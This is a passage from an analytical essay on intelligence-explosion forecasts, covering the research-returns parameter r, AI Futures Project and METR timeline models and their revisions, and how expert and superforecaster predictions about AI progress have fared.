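The assumption that *r* stays constant matters a great deal. In the basic growth equation with λ equal to 1, growth becomes ten times faster after about seven doublings of efficiency (roughly a 130-fold gain) if *r* is 1.9, but takes about twenty doublings (a millionfold gain) if *r* is 1.2. A millionfold gain is the lowest ceiling that Davidson and Houlden consider, and in their median case *r* falls below 1 after eight doublings. The tenfold figure is therefore plausible near the top of the range for *r* and doubtful near the bottom.

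The list of 22 names shows that eminent scientists, including some with access to unpublished results, take the possibility seriously, but it adds little independent evidence about *r*. It includes Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, who produced some of the best-known estimates of *r*, and the paper's own figure comes from Ho and Whitfill. Treating all of these as separate evidence for an explosion would count much of the same data several times.

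### Forecasts from the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, uses an explicit model to forecast the intelligence explosion. Its best-known forecaster is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that his median date for the explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing the scenario. Other team members had later medians, so the post suggests reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile case for speed.

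AI Futures Project's rebuilt model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous version had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before full automation. A few months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

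In the model, how fast progress becomes after that depends mainly on an assumption about whether AI's improvement at choosing experiments outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If it does, each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last, as when *r* is above 1. The forecast of an explosion therefore relies on AI rapidly getting better at choosing experiments, the ability that many of Field and colleagues' participants expected to be hardest to automate.

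In February 2026 METR published a simpler model by Thomas Kwa, with eight parameters, in which AI automates 99 per cent of AI research in about 2032. This milestone is harder to reach than an automated coder, so the later date doesn't necessarily contradict Kokotajlo's. Kwa based his model on the AI Futures Project's, so any agreement between the two would be weaker evidence than agreement between independent models.

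The group changed its forecast again in November 2026, the same month METR published its assessment of Anthropic. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites the update as "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The update may have been a response to METR's findings, but the timing doesn't establish that. In less than three years, the group's dates have moved from 2027 towards the end of the decade and back. Frequent revision is sensible when the evidence changes quickly, but it also means that none of these dates can be relied on to within a year.

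### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts about AI research have a mixed record so far. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and superforecasters. In one survey, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would score 14 per cent on a test of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent on one set of the problems soon after the survey closed. The problems change over time, so later scores could be lower, but the institute concluded that the experts were substantially underestimating progress.

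Participants in another survey did better. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that their combined forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, too low on the growth of AI companies' revenue, and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Their median date for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task was 2030, which is unusually early. Epoch AI notes that about half of the questions were on benchmarks related to AI research.

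These successes are a reason to take the group's short-term forecasts seriously, but they provide little evidence about an explosion. A forecaster can predict next year's benchmark scores by extending the current trend, whereas an explosion would be a sharp break from it. The sceptical experts may still be right about the feedback loop even though they underestimated a programming score.

Even a resolved forecast is useful only if everyone agrees on what the forecasters predicted. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what percentage of panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The average answer for "rapid" was 23 per cent, which the institute at first reported as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that an expected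 share of panellists is not a probability of rapid progress. If every panellist were certain that 23 per cent of the panel would choose "rapid", the average answer would be 23 per cent, even though they all expected most of the panel to choose something else. The institute later corrected the report's wording.
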